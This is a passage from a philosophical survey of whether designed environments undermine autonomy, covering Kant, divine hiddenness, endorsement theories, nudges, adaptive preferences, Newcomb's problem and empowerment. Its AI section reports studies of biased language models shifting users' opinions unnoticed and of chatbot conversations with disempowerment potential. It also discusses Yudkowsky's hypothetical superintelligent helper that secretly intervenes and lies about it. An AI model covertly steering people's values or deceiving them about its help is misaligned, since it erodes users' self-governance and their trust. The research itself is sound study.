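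This reply also keeps the argument from applying to ordinary life. A community that trains Betty to reason in a certain way affects what she does through her judgement, and so does an ordinary upbringing. If she had reached the opposite conclusion, she would probably have pressed the other button. Cohen says he constructed his cases not to differ in this sort of way. But if Betty's judgement doesn't affect what she does in the last case either, she isn't an ordinary person who happens to believe in determinism. If it does, that case differs from the first in a relevant way. The dairy worker can therefore know a great deal about her upbringing and still sensibly deliberate about whether to move to the laundry.

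### Kant's puppet show

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues that we are morally better off not being able to prove that God exists or that the soul is immortal. If we had this knowledge, "God and eternity with their awful majesty would stand unceasingly before our eyes". People would obey the moral law, but mostly from fear, occasionally from hope, and never from duty. Human conduct would become mechanical, like a puppet show in which "everything would gesticulate well but there would be no life in the figures".

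Shaul (2024), in *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, reconstructs the argument in detail. Its central part runs roughly as follows:

1. If we knew that God exists and that the soul is immortal, we would know that God will reward our virtue and punish our vice.
2. Hope and fear would then always give us a sufficient motive to do what the moral law requires.
3. So we would never experience a conflict between what we want and what we ought to do.
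4. Without this conflict we would never need to strengthen our reason against our desires, and so we never would.
5. We would therefore always act from hope or fear, and never from duty.
6. Only actions done from duty have moral worth, so neither our actions nor we ourselves would have any.

Kant adds that the highest good, which combines perfect virtue with the happiness it deserves, would then be impossible. He concludes that our ignorance suits us very well.

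God could not avoid the problem by rewarding only those who act from duty, because a person who tried to act from duty in order to get the reward would still be acting from hope. A human designer who offered prizes for sincerity would face the same difficulty.

Several of the steps are open to doubt. The first fails if someone can know that a supreme being underlies everything without knowing that it judges us. Shaul thinks a Kantian could answer that this would not really be knowledge of God. The first step is much weaker for human designers, since you can know that somebody planned a town without knowing that the planner will reward you for anything.

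People seem less prudent than the second step requires. Many religious believers do wrong, and people regularly give up their long-term good for something they want now. Jens Timmermann, a Kant scholar, replies on Kant's behalf that a concern for our overall happiness would outweigh any such temptation. Kant was also imagining knowledge as certain as sight, which few believers claim to have. Even so, some doctors smoke, though they know the risks about as well as anyone can.

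Eric Watkins objects to the fourth step, arguing that people may develop a capacity they don't strictly need. Children first behave well because they hope for rewards and fear punishment, and later learn to do what is right because it is right. Timmermann and Tyler Paytas reply that Kant thinks we discover this ability only when duty and desire conflict. In Kant's example, a man must choose between giving false evidence against an innocent person and being hanged. He realises that he could refuse, whether or not he would. Shaul wonders why imagining such a man wouldn't be enough. Kant recommends teaching children with stories about people who refused to give false evidence against Anne Boleyn.

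Watkins's other objection, to the fifth step, is harder for Kant to answer. Kant holds that people are always able to do their duty because it is their duty, whatever else they may want. A woman who could see God and eternity before her would know that keeping her promise would be rewarded, but she could still keep it because she promised. Shaul leaves open whether Kant can reply, since that depends on how much moral development Kant's theory requires.

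A more modest version of Kant's worry survives this objection. Suppose a prisoner knows that the governor sees everything he does and will release him early for good behaviour, and he behaves perfectly for two years. He may have become a better man, or he may only want to get out, and he may not be able to tell which. He can still act well for good reasons, but knowing about the governor's scheme has taken away most of his chances to find out whether he does.

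The soup lesson in Walden Two puts children through the kind of conflict Kant describes, though the Planners want them to have few such conflicts as adults. Kant might well object to that, but he would be objecting to how the Planners shape people's wants, since residents who had never heard of the Planners would lack the conflict too.

### Distance, threats and rewards

Later philosophers of religion took up Kant's idea to explain why God's existence isn't obvious. John Hick argued that God created people at an *epistemic distance*, in a world that can be understood either with or without God. In *The Problem of Evil*, he describes a person as a relatively free and self-directing agent. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* explains that, in Hick's view, people have to make an effort to find God because the world is ambiguous, and this "cognitive freedom" gives them a real though relative autonomy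 in relation to their creator.

*An epistemically distant God?* notes that commentators disagree about whether Hick meant this freedom to be the freedom to believe in God, the freedom to choose between good and evil, or something else. The difference matters when the designers are human. A resident of Walden Two can't seriously doubt that the Planners exist, but losing the freedom to doubt an obvious fact does her no harm. If knowing about a designer damages her choices, it must do so by affecting her freedom to choose what to do.

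Michael Murray argues that if God's existence were plain, many of us would have such strong incentives to behave well that we could no longer freely choose between good and evil, and so could not be responsible for the characters we developed. As Lovering (2004) explains in *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance*, Murray holds that a threat coerces a person into an action when it gives him a desire so compelling that he couldn't reasonably choose anything else. Murray's example is a mugger who presses a gun into his back and demands his money.

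Not every threat overwhelms the person threatened. Spiegel, in a lecture on Murray's argument, lists the factors that matter: how harmful the person takes the consequences to be (the threat's strength), how likely they are, how soon they would follow, how clear it is that there is a threat at all, and how far the person disregards his own well-being ("wantonness"). The mugger's threat is severe, likely, immediate and unmistakable, so only an unusually reckless victim would resist. A library fine is clear and almost certain, but too small to overwhelm anybody. The threat of lung cancer is severe, but it is uncertain and decades away, and many smokers keep smoking. Eternal punishment is as severe as a threat can be, so on Murray's account God can leave us free only by making the threat less clear.

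Lovering objects that God's hiding causes the same problem that Murray wants to avoid. Some people, through no fault of their own, find little evidence for God. Some of them also believe that nothing is right or wrong unless God exists, and so conclude that nothing is. They can't intend to do good or evil, because they don't think either exists, and Lovering argues that they can't develop good or bad characters either. This group is fairly small, but Murray's argument also requires only that some people would lose their freedom if God didn't hide.

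*God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action* (2001) raises a different objection, about how much we would have to know. It accepts that an intimate and enduring relationship with God might plausibly reduce our moral autonomy, but finds it less plausible that somewhat more evidence than we now have would do so. A person can have some evidence that someone is watching without having the watcher constantly in view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God*, critics have also argued that people could have the goods hiddenness is supposed to protect while fully aware of being in a relationship with God. Children have something like this with their parents, whose existence, rules and punishments they know all about.

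### What the designer would have to be like

Cohen's argument requires a designer who completely determines what a person does, through causes that she can't affect. If the criticism above is right, the designer must also do this regardless of what the person concludes. The cafeteria staff don't determine what a diner chooses. A diner who knows why the salad is at eye level can still take the chips, and she can deliberate about her lunch in the ordinary way, with the staff's purpose as one more thing to consider. Even Betty's scientists don't tell her how the coin landed. If they did, the future would no longer be open as far as she knew, unless she could prove them wrong.

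Kant's argument requires a designer who attaches rewards or punishments to people's conduct that they can neither doubt nor reasonably ignore. The designer doesn't have to determine anything. Nudges by definition involve no such incentives, so the applicant for a driving licence faces no penalty for declining to be an organ donor. Frazier's Planners do use rewards, but they offer the dairy worker nothing like eternal bliss, and Frazier says she can change her job without ruining her life.

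Some human arrangements do come close to what Murray describes. Suppose a mining company owns every house in a town, and everyone knows that it dismisses and evicts any miner who attends a union meeting. The threat is severe, nearly certain, immediate and clear. The miners can still think about whether to go, but most of them couldn't reasonably choose to, and we can infer little about their opinion of the union from their staying away. In a sense their knowledge causes the trouble, because they couldn't fear a policy they had never heard of. But keeping the policy secret wouldn't help them, because they would go to the meeting without fear and then lose their homes.

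## The view that informed acceptance is enough for autonomy

On the third view, if a person learns how she came by her wants, thinks about it properly and still accepts them, they are her own, whoever planned them. Knowing about a designer doesn't take the worth out of people's choices, as Kant thought certain knowledge of God would, and it can even serve as a test of whether their wants are their own. The dairy worker who has read Frazier and doesn't mind would then be governing herself, even though the Planners shaped what she wants.

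### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt gave the view its basic structure in 1971. An addict has a *first-order desire* for his drug, but he may want his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. The unwilling addict takes the drug despite such a volition, so his will isn't free. The will of a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him, isn't free either. Philosophers who apply this to autonomy hold that a person governs herself when she acts on the desire she wants to act on.

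Frankfurt says in his paper, in a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, that a person may feel a lack of freedom on realising that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The Planners arranged the dairy worker's match, so it is neither her own doing nor chance, and she might well feel something similar. On Frankfurt's hard-line view that origins don't matter, though, reading Frazier's account changes nothing as long as she still wants her liking for useful work to move her.

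Gerald Dworkin kept the two levels of desire but added a condition about how a person comes to approve of her desires. She needs *procedural independence*, which means that nobody has secured her approval by manipulating her, deceiving her or withholding relevant information. The condition doesn't restrict what she may approve of. A novice who knows what a monastery is like and decides to obey the abbot can be procedurally independent, even though he will seldom do as he pleases. Knowledge matters more for Dworkin than for Frankfurt, because a designer who hides the arrangement may undermine a person's approval of it, and disclosure removes that particular fault.

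Both accounts rely on the idea that people "identify with" some of their desires. John Christman argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) that this idea is ambiguous. If identifying with a desire only means admitting that you have it, an addict can identify with his craving. If it means approving of the desire, the standard is too high, because people have many authentic traits that they don't fully approve of. For example, a man who regrets his impatience may still be the author of his impatient remarks.

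### Christman's test

Christman therefore looks for the absence of rejection instead of the presence of approval. Quante (2013), in *Autonomous by Default*, quotes the version of the test that Christman published in 2009. It applies to the basic values and commitments around which a person organises her life. She is autonomous with respect to one of them if the following conditions hold:

1. She is able to form intentions on the basis of the value and carry them out.
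2. She has a general capacity to reflect critically on the value and on the other basic things that motivate her.
3. We imagine her reflecting on the value at length, in a variety of conditions, and in the light of an adequate description of how she came to have it.
4. After this reflection she would not be *alienated* from the value. That is, she would not feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life, as someone with her lasting sense of who she is would tell it.
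5. Nothing distorts the reflection we are imagining.

The reflection in Christman's test is hypothetical. A woman who has never thought about her upbringing can pass the test, provided she wouldn't reject her values if she did think about it. So on Christman's account, learning about the designer doesn't make anyone autonomous. It allows a person to carry out a test that she would have passed or failed anyway.

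Suppose Ruth and Miriam went to a boarding school whose founder wanted to produce doctors for poor districts. He chose bedtime stories about heroic physicians, sent the girls to help at a clinic when he judged them most impressionable, and told the staff to praise anyone who mentioned medicine. Both women became doctors and enjoy the work. At forty they read the founder's papers, which record what he did and why.

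Ruth is startled. She rereads the stories, talks to old schoolmates who went into law, and decides that the founder was a schemer who happened to point her towards a good life. She can tell her own story with him in it. Miriam has always told people she had a calling. She now feels that the calling was his, and she can't describe her career without making herself a character in his plan. She wants to be rid of the ambition.

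If nothing distorted their thinking, Ruth is autonomous in her commitment to medicine and Miriam isn't, even though the school treated them alike. If Miriam would have reacted the same way at thirty, she already lacked this autonomy then, while she was happily seeing patients. The papers revealed this problem rather than causing it, and she can now do something about it, perhaps by leaving medicine or by finding reasons to stay that don't depend on the founder's stories.

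A person might also resent what the founder did but keep the ambition he gave her. Christman's earlier version of the test, from 1991, concerned whether she would have resisted the development of the desire if she had been paying attention to it. Someone who would have walked out of the clinic at twelve if she had known why she was there might fail that version and pass the later one. The later version seems better, since people can be right to object to how they were taught something and still be glad to know it.

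Quante mainly objects that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation it takes to fail his test. Christman sometimes describes alienation as a decided wish to repudiate a trait, and in an earlier essay he connects it with being unable to present even a minimally settled sense of oneself to others. Very few people who discover that someone designed their environment will be in that state. If only they fail, Quante thinks, the test is too weak. But if every twinge of unease counts, the test becomes as demanding as the requirement of approval that Christman wanted to avoid. He himself thinks some ironic acceptance of our inner tensions is inevitable. Most of Ruth's and Miriam's schoolmates would probably fall somewhere between the two, and the test gives little guidance about such people.

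Quante prefers to presume that people are autonomous until we have a reason to doubt it. The founder's papers seem to be such a reason. On this approach, they would raise the question of whether each pupil's ambition is autonomous, which Ruth has partly answered.

### Four conditions for arranging options

Mills (2015), in *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture*, asks when nudges, which mostly leave people's basic values alone, are compatible with self-rule. His main concern is with policies that have legitimate aims other than protecting people from themselves, such as organ donation. He argues that a nudge does not threaten a person's autonomy if it meets four conditions:

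- *Her own ends.* It helps her pursue goals that are authentically hers.
- *Easy avoidance.* She can opt out at negligible cost.
- *Publicity.* The policy is open to scrutiny. On a stronger version, the policy-maker must also have reasons for it that he believes the people affected are likely to share.
- *Transparency.* She can know both what type of nudge the institution uses and which particular choices it has arranged.

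Knowing only the type is close to general awareness, and Mills thinks the person being nudged needs to know both to avoid the nudge easily.

A default can meet the conditions if people can adjust it. For example, a firm could ask its staff what they are saving for, set each person's pension contribution accordingly, publish its reasons and let anyone change the rate with one click. Mills also approves of prompts to make an active choice, and of some selective presentation of information.

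Riccardo Rebonato objects that a nudge can't be both effective and easy to avoid. If a default works because people never get round to changing it, they are free to change it in principle but not in practice. Mills replies that this is a problem only when the nudge steers a person away from what she wants. An employee who means to save more loses nothing if inertia keeps her in a scheme that increases her savings.

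Another critic, Mark White, doubts that policy-makers can know what people really want. In response, Mills proposes helping people compare a decision with their other preferences, for instance by asking how it differs from their usual choices. This works better for prompts than for defaults, because a firm that sets one contribution rate for ten thousand people will be wrong about some of them. Rebonato's objection still applies to those people.

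Mills's conditions explain reasonably well when a pension form respects self-rule. They are less useful for a school or community that forms people's values, because we can apply the first condition only if we can already tell which ends are authentically theirs. For example, a dairy could suit the dairy worker's tastes perfectly even if those tastes weren't her own.

### Whether the designer also produced the acceptance

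The main objection to this view is that a designer who can give people their wants can also make them content with having those wants. Ruth judged the founder's methods by standards she had partly learned at his school. Even if he never tried to make his pupils forgiving, a cleverer founder might have tried to.

This brings back an old problem for Frankfurt. If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it, we can ask what makes the endorsement mine, and we can ask the same about every further endorsement. Frankfurt's later work proposes that the series stops when a person is *wholehearted*, committed to a desire without reservation. But skilled educators can produce wholehearted people, so the wholeheartedness of Walden Two's residents did not reassure Kane.

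Christman and Alfred Mele try to stop the regress by restricting how the reflection comes about, as in the fifth step of the test. Much then depends on what counts as distortion. If any influence of a person's upbringing on her judgement counts, nobody passes, because everyone reflects with habits learned from other people. If only things like terror, drugs and lies count, a patient designer can still get the answer he wants without using any of them.

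A more promising standard is whether the upbringing left Ruth able to withhold acceptance. Her school might have taught its pupils to argue with their teachers and introduced them to people who had given up medicine. Or it might have made them feel ill whenever they criticised the founder. Her acceptance would be much better evidence of autonomy in the first case. We can also apply Christman's phrase "over a variety of conditions" by imagining Ruth thinking about her career while abroad, after a bad year, or among people who have never heard of the school. She fails Christman's test if she would accept it only under the founder's influence.

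The standard doesn't completely remove the difficulty, because a designer might produce an acceptance that would pass every reasonable test. But then it is hard to say how Ruth differs from someone whose parents lovingly raised her to share their deepest values, except that the founder planned it. Anyone who thinks the plan alone is decisive has to rely on the first view, that a life arranged by another agent isn't one's own.

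Some philosophers, including Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana, conclude that such reflection is not enough and that autonomy also requires some form of *substantive independence*, such as freedom from other people's constraint in forming one's desires and plans. That requirement would explain what is wrong with a thoroughly controlled life that the person living it accepts. Christman objects that the requirement makes autonomy depend on which ways of life the theorist approves of. For example, a monk who freely chose a life of obedience might no longer count as autonomous.

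### Sour grapes

The political theorist Jon Elster gave a famous version of the objection in *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour and that he doesn't want them. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*, which forms when a person's wants adjust to the options left to her without her intending or noticing it. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a retired runner might take up swimming, and from learning. Someone who has tried both town and country life and prefers the country won't usually change her mind because a flat in town becomes available, whereas the fox may want the grapes again once he can reach them.

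Designers can lead people to stop wanting an option by withholding it and waiting, without teaching them anything. Knowing this gives people some protection, since a fox who realises why he stopped wanting grapes may begin to want them again. But he may also accept that he doesn't want them now, whatever the reason. He would then pass Christman's test if nothing distorted his reflection. Elster would still consider his contentment a poor reason for keeping the grapes out of his reach.

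Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) applies this point to politics. She describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. A government that judged people's lives only by how satisfied they were would have had no reason to help these women. Nussbaum therefore judges lives by a list of central capabilities, which includes bodily health, practical reason and some control over one's environment. She holds that people have a claim to a threshold level of each capability, even if they accept living below it.

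Serene Khader argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) that adaptive preferences don't always show a lack of autonomy. By adaptive preferences she means those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we think the person might change after scrutinising them and living in better conditions. A woman who eats last and least may have thought hard about her position and decided not to risk losing her husband's support. Khader wants development workers to discuss with her what a good life requires, rather than assume that she can't think for herself.

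If Khader is right, some of the most troubling cases of contentment don't refute the acceptance view, because a preference can be a person's own and still be bad for her. We also can't infer much about well-run communities from deprived villages. The dairy worker has food, health care and satisfying work. Nussbaum would object mainly that the worker has no political say, and she could do so without deciding whether the worker's liking for cows is authentic.

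### Taking contented people at their word

Critics of the acceptance view sometimes underestimate the danger of denying that contented people are autonomous. In ordinary life, an adult's autonomy is part of what protects her from other people's attempts to run her life for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must cover most adults who are not living with debilitating conditions or under oppression. Quante similarly warns that a theory that sets the standard for autonomy too high ends up justifying paternalism. If Ruth's colleagues could dismiss whatever she said about her school as a product of the school's influence, she could not defend her choice to them.

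Christman adds, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, that people in a diverse society disagree deeply about lives of obedience. He also notes that his own standard is fairly strict, because it excludes endorsement given in conditions that effectively prevent reflection. He thinks it is unclear whether the victims of oppression critics have in mind would meet it.

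Miriam's recoil could also have causes she didn't choose. Perhaps she grew up with films in which everyone admirable is self-made. Yet her reaction is better evidence than Ruth's in one respect, because the founder was trying to produce acceptance, not recoil. We can still believe Ruth, especially if she has heard Miriam out and had a real chance to disagree with the founder. Even someone who doubts that Ruth's ambition is her own has no right to make her give up medicine.

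### Values shaped by AI advice

Ruth could examine the founder's influence because he wrote it down, but many influences on people's values leave no record. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss this problem for people who use AI systems to help them make decisions. They argue that a person can judge whether a change in her values fits who she is only if she can become aware of the change.

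Buijsman and colleagues draw some of their evidence from a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased one way or the other. They tended to write what the model favoured, and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10 per cent of participants noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 per cent when it didn't. In another 2023 experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. These experiments show influence persisting for a short time after the help ends, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating that such changes add up to different values over years.

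One proposal is to use "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that get users to stop and think, along with systems that adapt to each user's values. The interruptions would give users some of the awareness that the acceptance view requires, though researchers don't yet know how well they work. Adaptation is risky because a system that closely fits a person's present values may also give her no occasion to examine them.

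In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The four authors, two of whom work at Anthropic, count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Transcripts seldom reveal someone's real values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each problem. For value judgements, the severe level means that a user systematically hands her moral judgement over to the chatbot. Another Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

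Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports them in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. Users often asked whether they were in the wrong, or what message to send to a partner, and accepted the answer with little argument. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their agency rather than being passively manipulated.

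Sharma and colleagues also found signs that some users had come to hold false beliefs (0.048 per cent of conversations) or had acted against their values (0.018 per cent). Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements in this sample, but they could detect only what users mentioned in the same conversation.

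The researchers also examined a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against her values or made a judgement untrue to them. This drop isn't surprising, since the signs the researchers looked for included expressions of regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs rated their conversations more favourably than average.

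Those last users come closest to the objection about produced acceptance, because the same conversation may have given them both a belief and their confidence in it. But a thumbs up isn't informed acceptance, since it doesn't show that a user has considered how the chatbot influenced her, let alone in a variety of conditions. Christman could say that many of these users would be alienated from their new convictions if they saw how they had acquired them. The study didn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it can't show whether he would be right.

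The ratings also matter because AI companies use human feedback to train their models. A company that relied on quick approval would train its chatbot to win users' acceptance, which would then be poor evidence that the chatbot's influence was harmless. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

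## The view that agency depends on whether choices still change outcomes

The fourth view holds that people have agency over an outcome to the extent that it has *counterfactual dependence* on their choices, meaning that it would have been different had they chosen differently. On this view, a designer who makes sure that things come out the same whatever people do can reduce their agency without changing their values. The dairy worker could accept everything the Planners did to her wants and still find that acting on those wants changes very little.

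### Help that leaves nothing to do

In *Free to Optimize*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) considers an extreme case, in which a benevolent superintelligent machine looks after people. He thinks of living by one's own strength as steering one's future towards what one prefers, while understanding at least some of how one's actions lead to their results. A helper steers the same future in roughly the same direction. Human helpers can't foresee or control much, so they leave plenty for the other person to do, but a superintelligence might not.

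Yudkowsky sees two dangers. Help can be so strong that a good outcome no longer depends on the person's own choices. People may also stop trying because they believe they can rely on help, like some children who grow up with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund.

Only the loss of motivation depends on what people believe. A helper could try to prevent it by promising never to step in, and then stepping in anyway when things went badly. Yudkowsky says this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank, though a superintelligence might lie more convincingly. He rejects it mainly because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. A secret helper would take that control from them while they still believed they had it, and discovering the helper might discourage them as well.

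### Four ways to give someone money

In Yudkowsky's main example, an AI forecasts that a person will make $999,750 if left alone. It aims for her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250, and she earns the rest as predicted. In one sense, she made 99.975 per cent of the money herself. But if she had done nothing, the AI would have given her the whole million, so in another sense her work made no difference.

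Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives her a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn what she can. She ends up with $1,999,750. The gift is four thousand times larger, yet he thinks it interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns is one she would not otherwise have had. He adds that this would not hold if the AI had given her the million because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750.

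The table shows her final sum at four levels of effort. It includes a fixed gift of $250 for comparison.

| She earns | Topped up to at least $1,000,000 | Fixed gift of $250 | Fixed gift of $1,000,000 | Adjusted to exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
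| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,250 | $2,200,000 | $1,999,750 |

If she earns $999,750, an onlooker can't tell the top-up from the fixed $250, or the fixed million from the exact target. Each pair differs only in what would have happened if she had put in more or less effort. The result therefore depends on whether the gift varies with her predicted effort, not on its size. Some welfare benefits have worked like the top-up, falling by a dollar for every dollar the claimant earned.

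Even the top-up leaves her some influence. Any earnings above a million dollars still increase her total. If she earns less, she ends up with a million dollars regardless, but she can still choose between a free year and a year of hard work. So it makes little sense to ask how much agency a person has without specifying which outcomes she has it over.

Knowing about the policy would help her here, because she could spend the year on something the AI isn't adjusting, such as learning the cello, instead of working for money she would have had anyway. She might lose her motivation to earn, as Yudkowsky fears, but earning less than a million dollars wouldn't have made her richer even if she hadn't known.

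### Newcomb's problem

The top-up column assumes that the AI would have given her more if she were going to do less work. But the AI hands over its $250 in advance and then leaves. If she stayed in bed after that, she would end the year with $250. Someone might therefore say that the final sum does depend on her work, and that the top-up column should match the one for the fixed $250.

This disagreement has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You have an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box in front of you, and you may take both or only the closed one. Yesterday a very reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that one, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

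"Two-boxers" argue that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way. "One-boxers" point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxers get $990,000 on average and two-boxers get $11,000.

The two sides disagree about how to imagine a different choice. A two-boxer keeps the contents of the closed box fixed, since nothing you do today can cause what the predictor did yesterday. A one-boxer like Yudkowsky lets the contents vary, because a predictor this good would have foreseen the different choice. The AI's $250 is like the money in the closed box. The woman's work made nearly all the difference if the $250 is kept fixed, and none if it varies with the forecast.

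We can worry about helpers without solving Newcomb's problem. If the AI waited until the end of the year and then made up any shortfall, two-boxers would agree that she was bound to end up with at least a million. The puzzle matters only when a helper acts first, based on a forecast, and doesn't intervene again.

### Whether the helper's reasoning should matter

Yudkowsky raises the objection that his own verdict makes the value of help depend on the helper's exact reasoning. The same $250 is harmless from one AI and objectionable from another, even if the person's life goes identically. That is a strange position for a one-boxer, since one-boxers like to say they care only about what works.

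He answers that people sometimes care how a result comes about. Nobody minds who cures cancer, but a person may well care whether she made her fortune or was given it. He also points out that an AI would be unlikely to have given exactly $250 if it wasn't aiming at a particular total.

A reader's comment under the essay suggests a better answer. Her ability to steer depends on what the AI *would have done* if she had worked more or less, which is a fact about its behaviour across different cases. Two AIs that reasoned in completely different ways would leave her equally able to steer if they produced the same column in the table. This makes the view much less mysterious. We judge people similarly, as when we think less of a friend's generosity after learning that he would have asked for the money back if we had voted differently.

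A harder objection comes from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. Jones does something for his own reasons, while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. Black never has to act. Frankfurt concluded that Jones can be responsible for what he did even though he could not have avoided it. Similarly, suppose the woman earns exactly $1,000,000 while the top-up AI watches and adds nothing. She would have had at least a million whatever she did, but she earned all of it herself.

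It would be odd to deny that she exercised agency that year, since she acted on her own reasons and her work produced the money. Counterfactual dependence seems to measure how much difference a person makes, which is not quite the same as how much she does. The view is stronger as an account of control over outcomes than of agency in general, and people have good reason to want both.

### Stable rules instead of a helper

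Yudkowsky draws his own proposal from law. He learned that a main reason courts follow precedent is predictability, which lets people sign contracts and make plans. He suggests that a superintelligence could similarly help people by giving them a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough to understand, and not intervening beyond that. He thinks people would pray to anything that resembled a god, but instead of praying to gravity to spare an aeroplane, they learn how gravity works and build the aeroplane accordingly. He admits that modern legal systems do badly by this standard, since no one can know all the regulations.

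Under stable rules, specific awareness would keep its value, because someone who works out a rule can use it for the rest of her life. That awareness may lose its value in Walden Two, where no practice is ever final.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers doubts that the improved rules could be simple, because the improvements people want tend to concern complicated things. For example, a rule that nobody may die in an accident would need something intelligent to apply it, which would bring back the helper.

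How the designer chooses the rules is also a problem. If it can forecast how everyone would respond to every possible set of rules, it can pick the set that leads to the results it wants, much as Diana picked a zygote, and never have to adjust anything afterwards. On Yudkowsky's one-boxing reasoning, the outcome would still not depend on what people chose, because the designer would have picked different rules if they had been going to choose differently. For choices to change outcomes, the designer would therefore also have to choose the rules without aiming at particular results for particular people, as human legislators mostly do because they have no alternative.

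### Games

People choose to enter some heavily designed environments, such as games. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that game designers work in the medium of agency. They set the player's goals, abilities and obstacles. A chess player, for example, can spend an hour trying to trap a king, a goal that doesn't matter to her outside the game. Nguyen points out that many people play mainly for the struggle, and try to win only because they can't have the struggle otherwise. An assistant that guaranteed a win would be useless to these players because it would remove the struggle.

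On the dependence view, a good game gives its player a lot of agency, because her moves affect the outcome and she can usually see why. Knowing that someone designed the game for her doesn't make her choices any less real. She can take up the goal when the game starts and drop it when the game ends, whereas the dairy worker never chose Frazier's goals and may not be able to drop them.

Nguyen also warns about *value capture*, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to pursue that instead. Fitness trackers, social media and university rankings can all have this effect. Suppose a man buys a tracker to improve his health, and six months later he is walking on a sprained ankle to reach ten thousand steps. His step count depends entirely on his own choices, and he knows who designed the tracker and what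 it counts. He has all the control the fourth view requires, but he is using it to pursue something he might well reject if he thought about it. For a person to run her own life, it therefore can't be enough that outcomes depend on her choices. It also matters whether she would endorse her aims.

### Measuring influence in bits

Computer scientists have a measure, *empowerment*, that makes part of the dependence view precise. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, define it as the largest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions, through its environment, to its later perceptions. Information theorists call this the channel capacity. Empowerment measures potential influence, so an agent that does nothing can still have plenty of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate its appeal with a corkscrew, which most people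 would rather own than not, even when they have no wine to open.

If *A* is the agent's action and *S* is what it perceives afterwards, empowerment is:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that if chance plays no part, this maximum simplifies to the base-two logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive.

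Suppose a woman can press any of four buttons, and each turns on a light of a different colour. Four distinguishable results give her log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a designer rewires the panel so that every button turns on the white light, she can still press whichever button she likes, but there is only one possible result, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the designer keeps the original wiring but overrides half of her presses at random, turning on a fifth light instead, she has 1 bit.

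The same calculation works for the four ways of giving money if the AI pays at the end of the year and she chooses among the four levels of effort. With either fixed gift, her choices can lead to four different final sums, which is 2 bits. With the top-up they can lead to two, which is 1 bit, and with the exact target they can lead to only one, which is 0 bits.

The answer changes if the AI pays in advance, based on a forecast. Klyubin and colleagues calculate empowerment from the causal effects of actions, as if a random source chose them independently of everything else. A gift that has already arrived therefore counts as fixed, so the top-up scores 2 bits, the same as the fixed $250. In effect, the measure matches the two-boxer's reasoning and misses the kind of help that worried Yudkowsky most.

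Empowerment also requires that the agent can perceive its influence. If the woman can't see the lights, her empowerment is 0 bits even when every button works, because she can't learn what any of them does. A designer can therefore reduce people's empowerment just by hiding the results of their choices.

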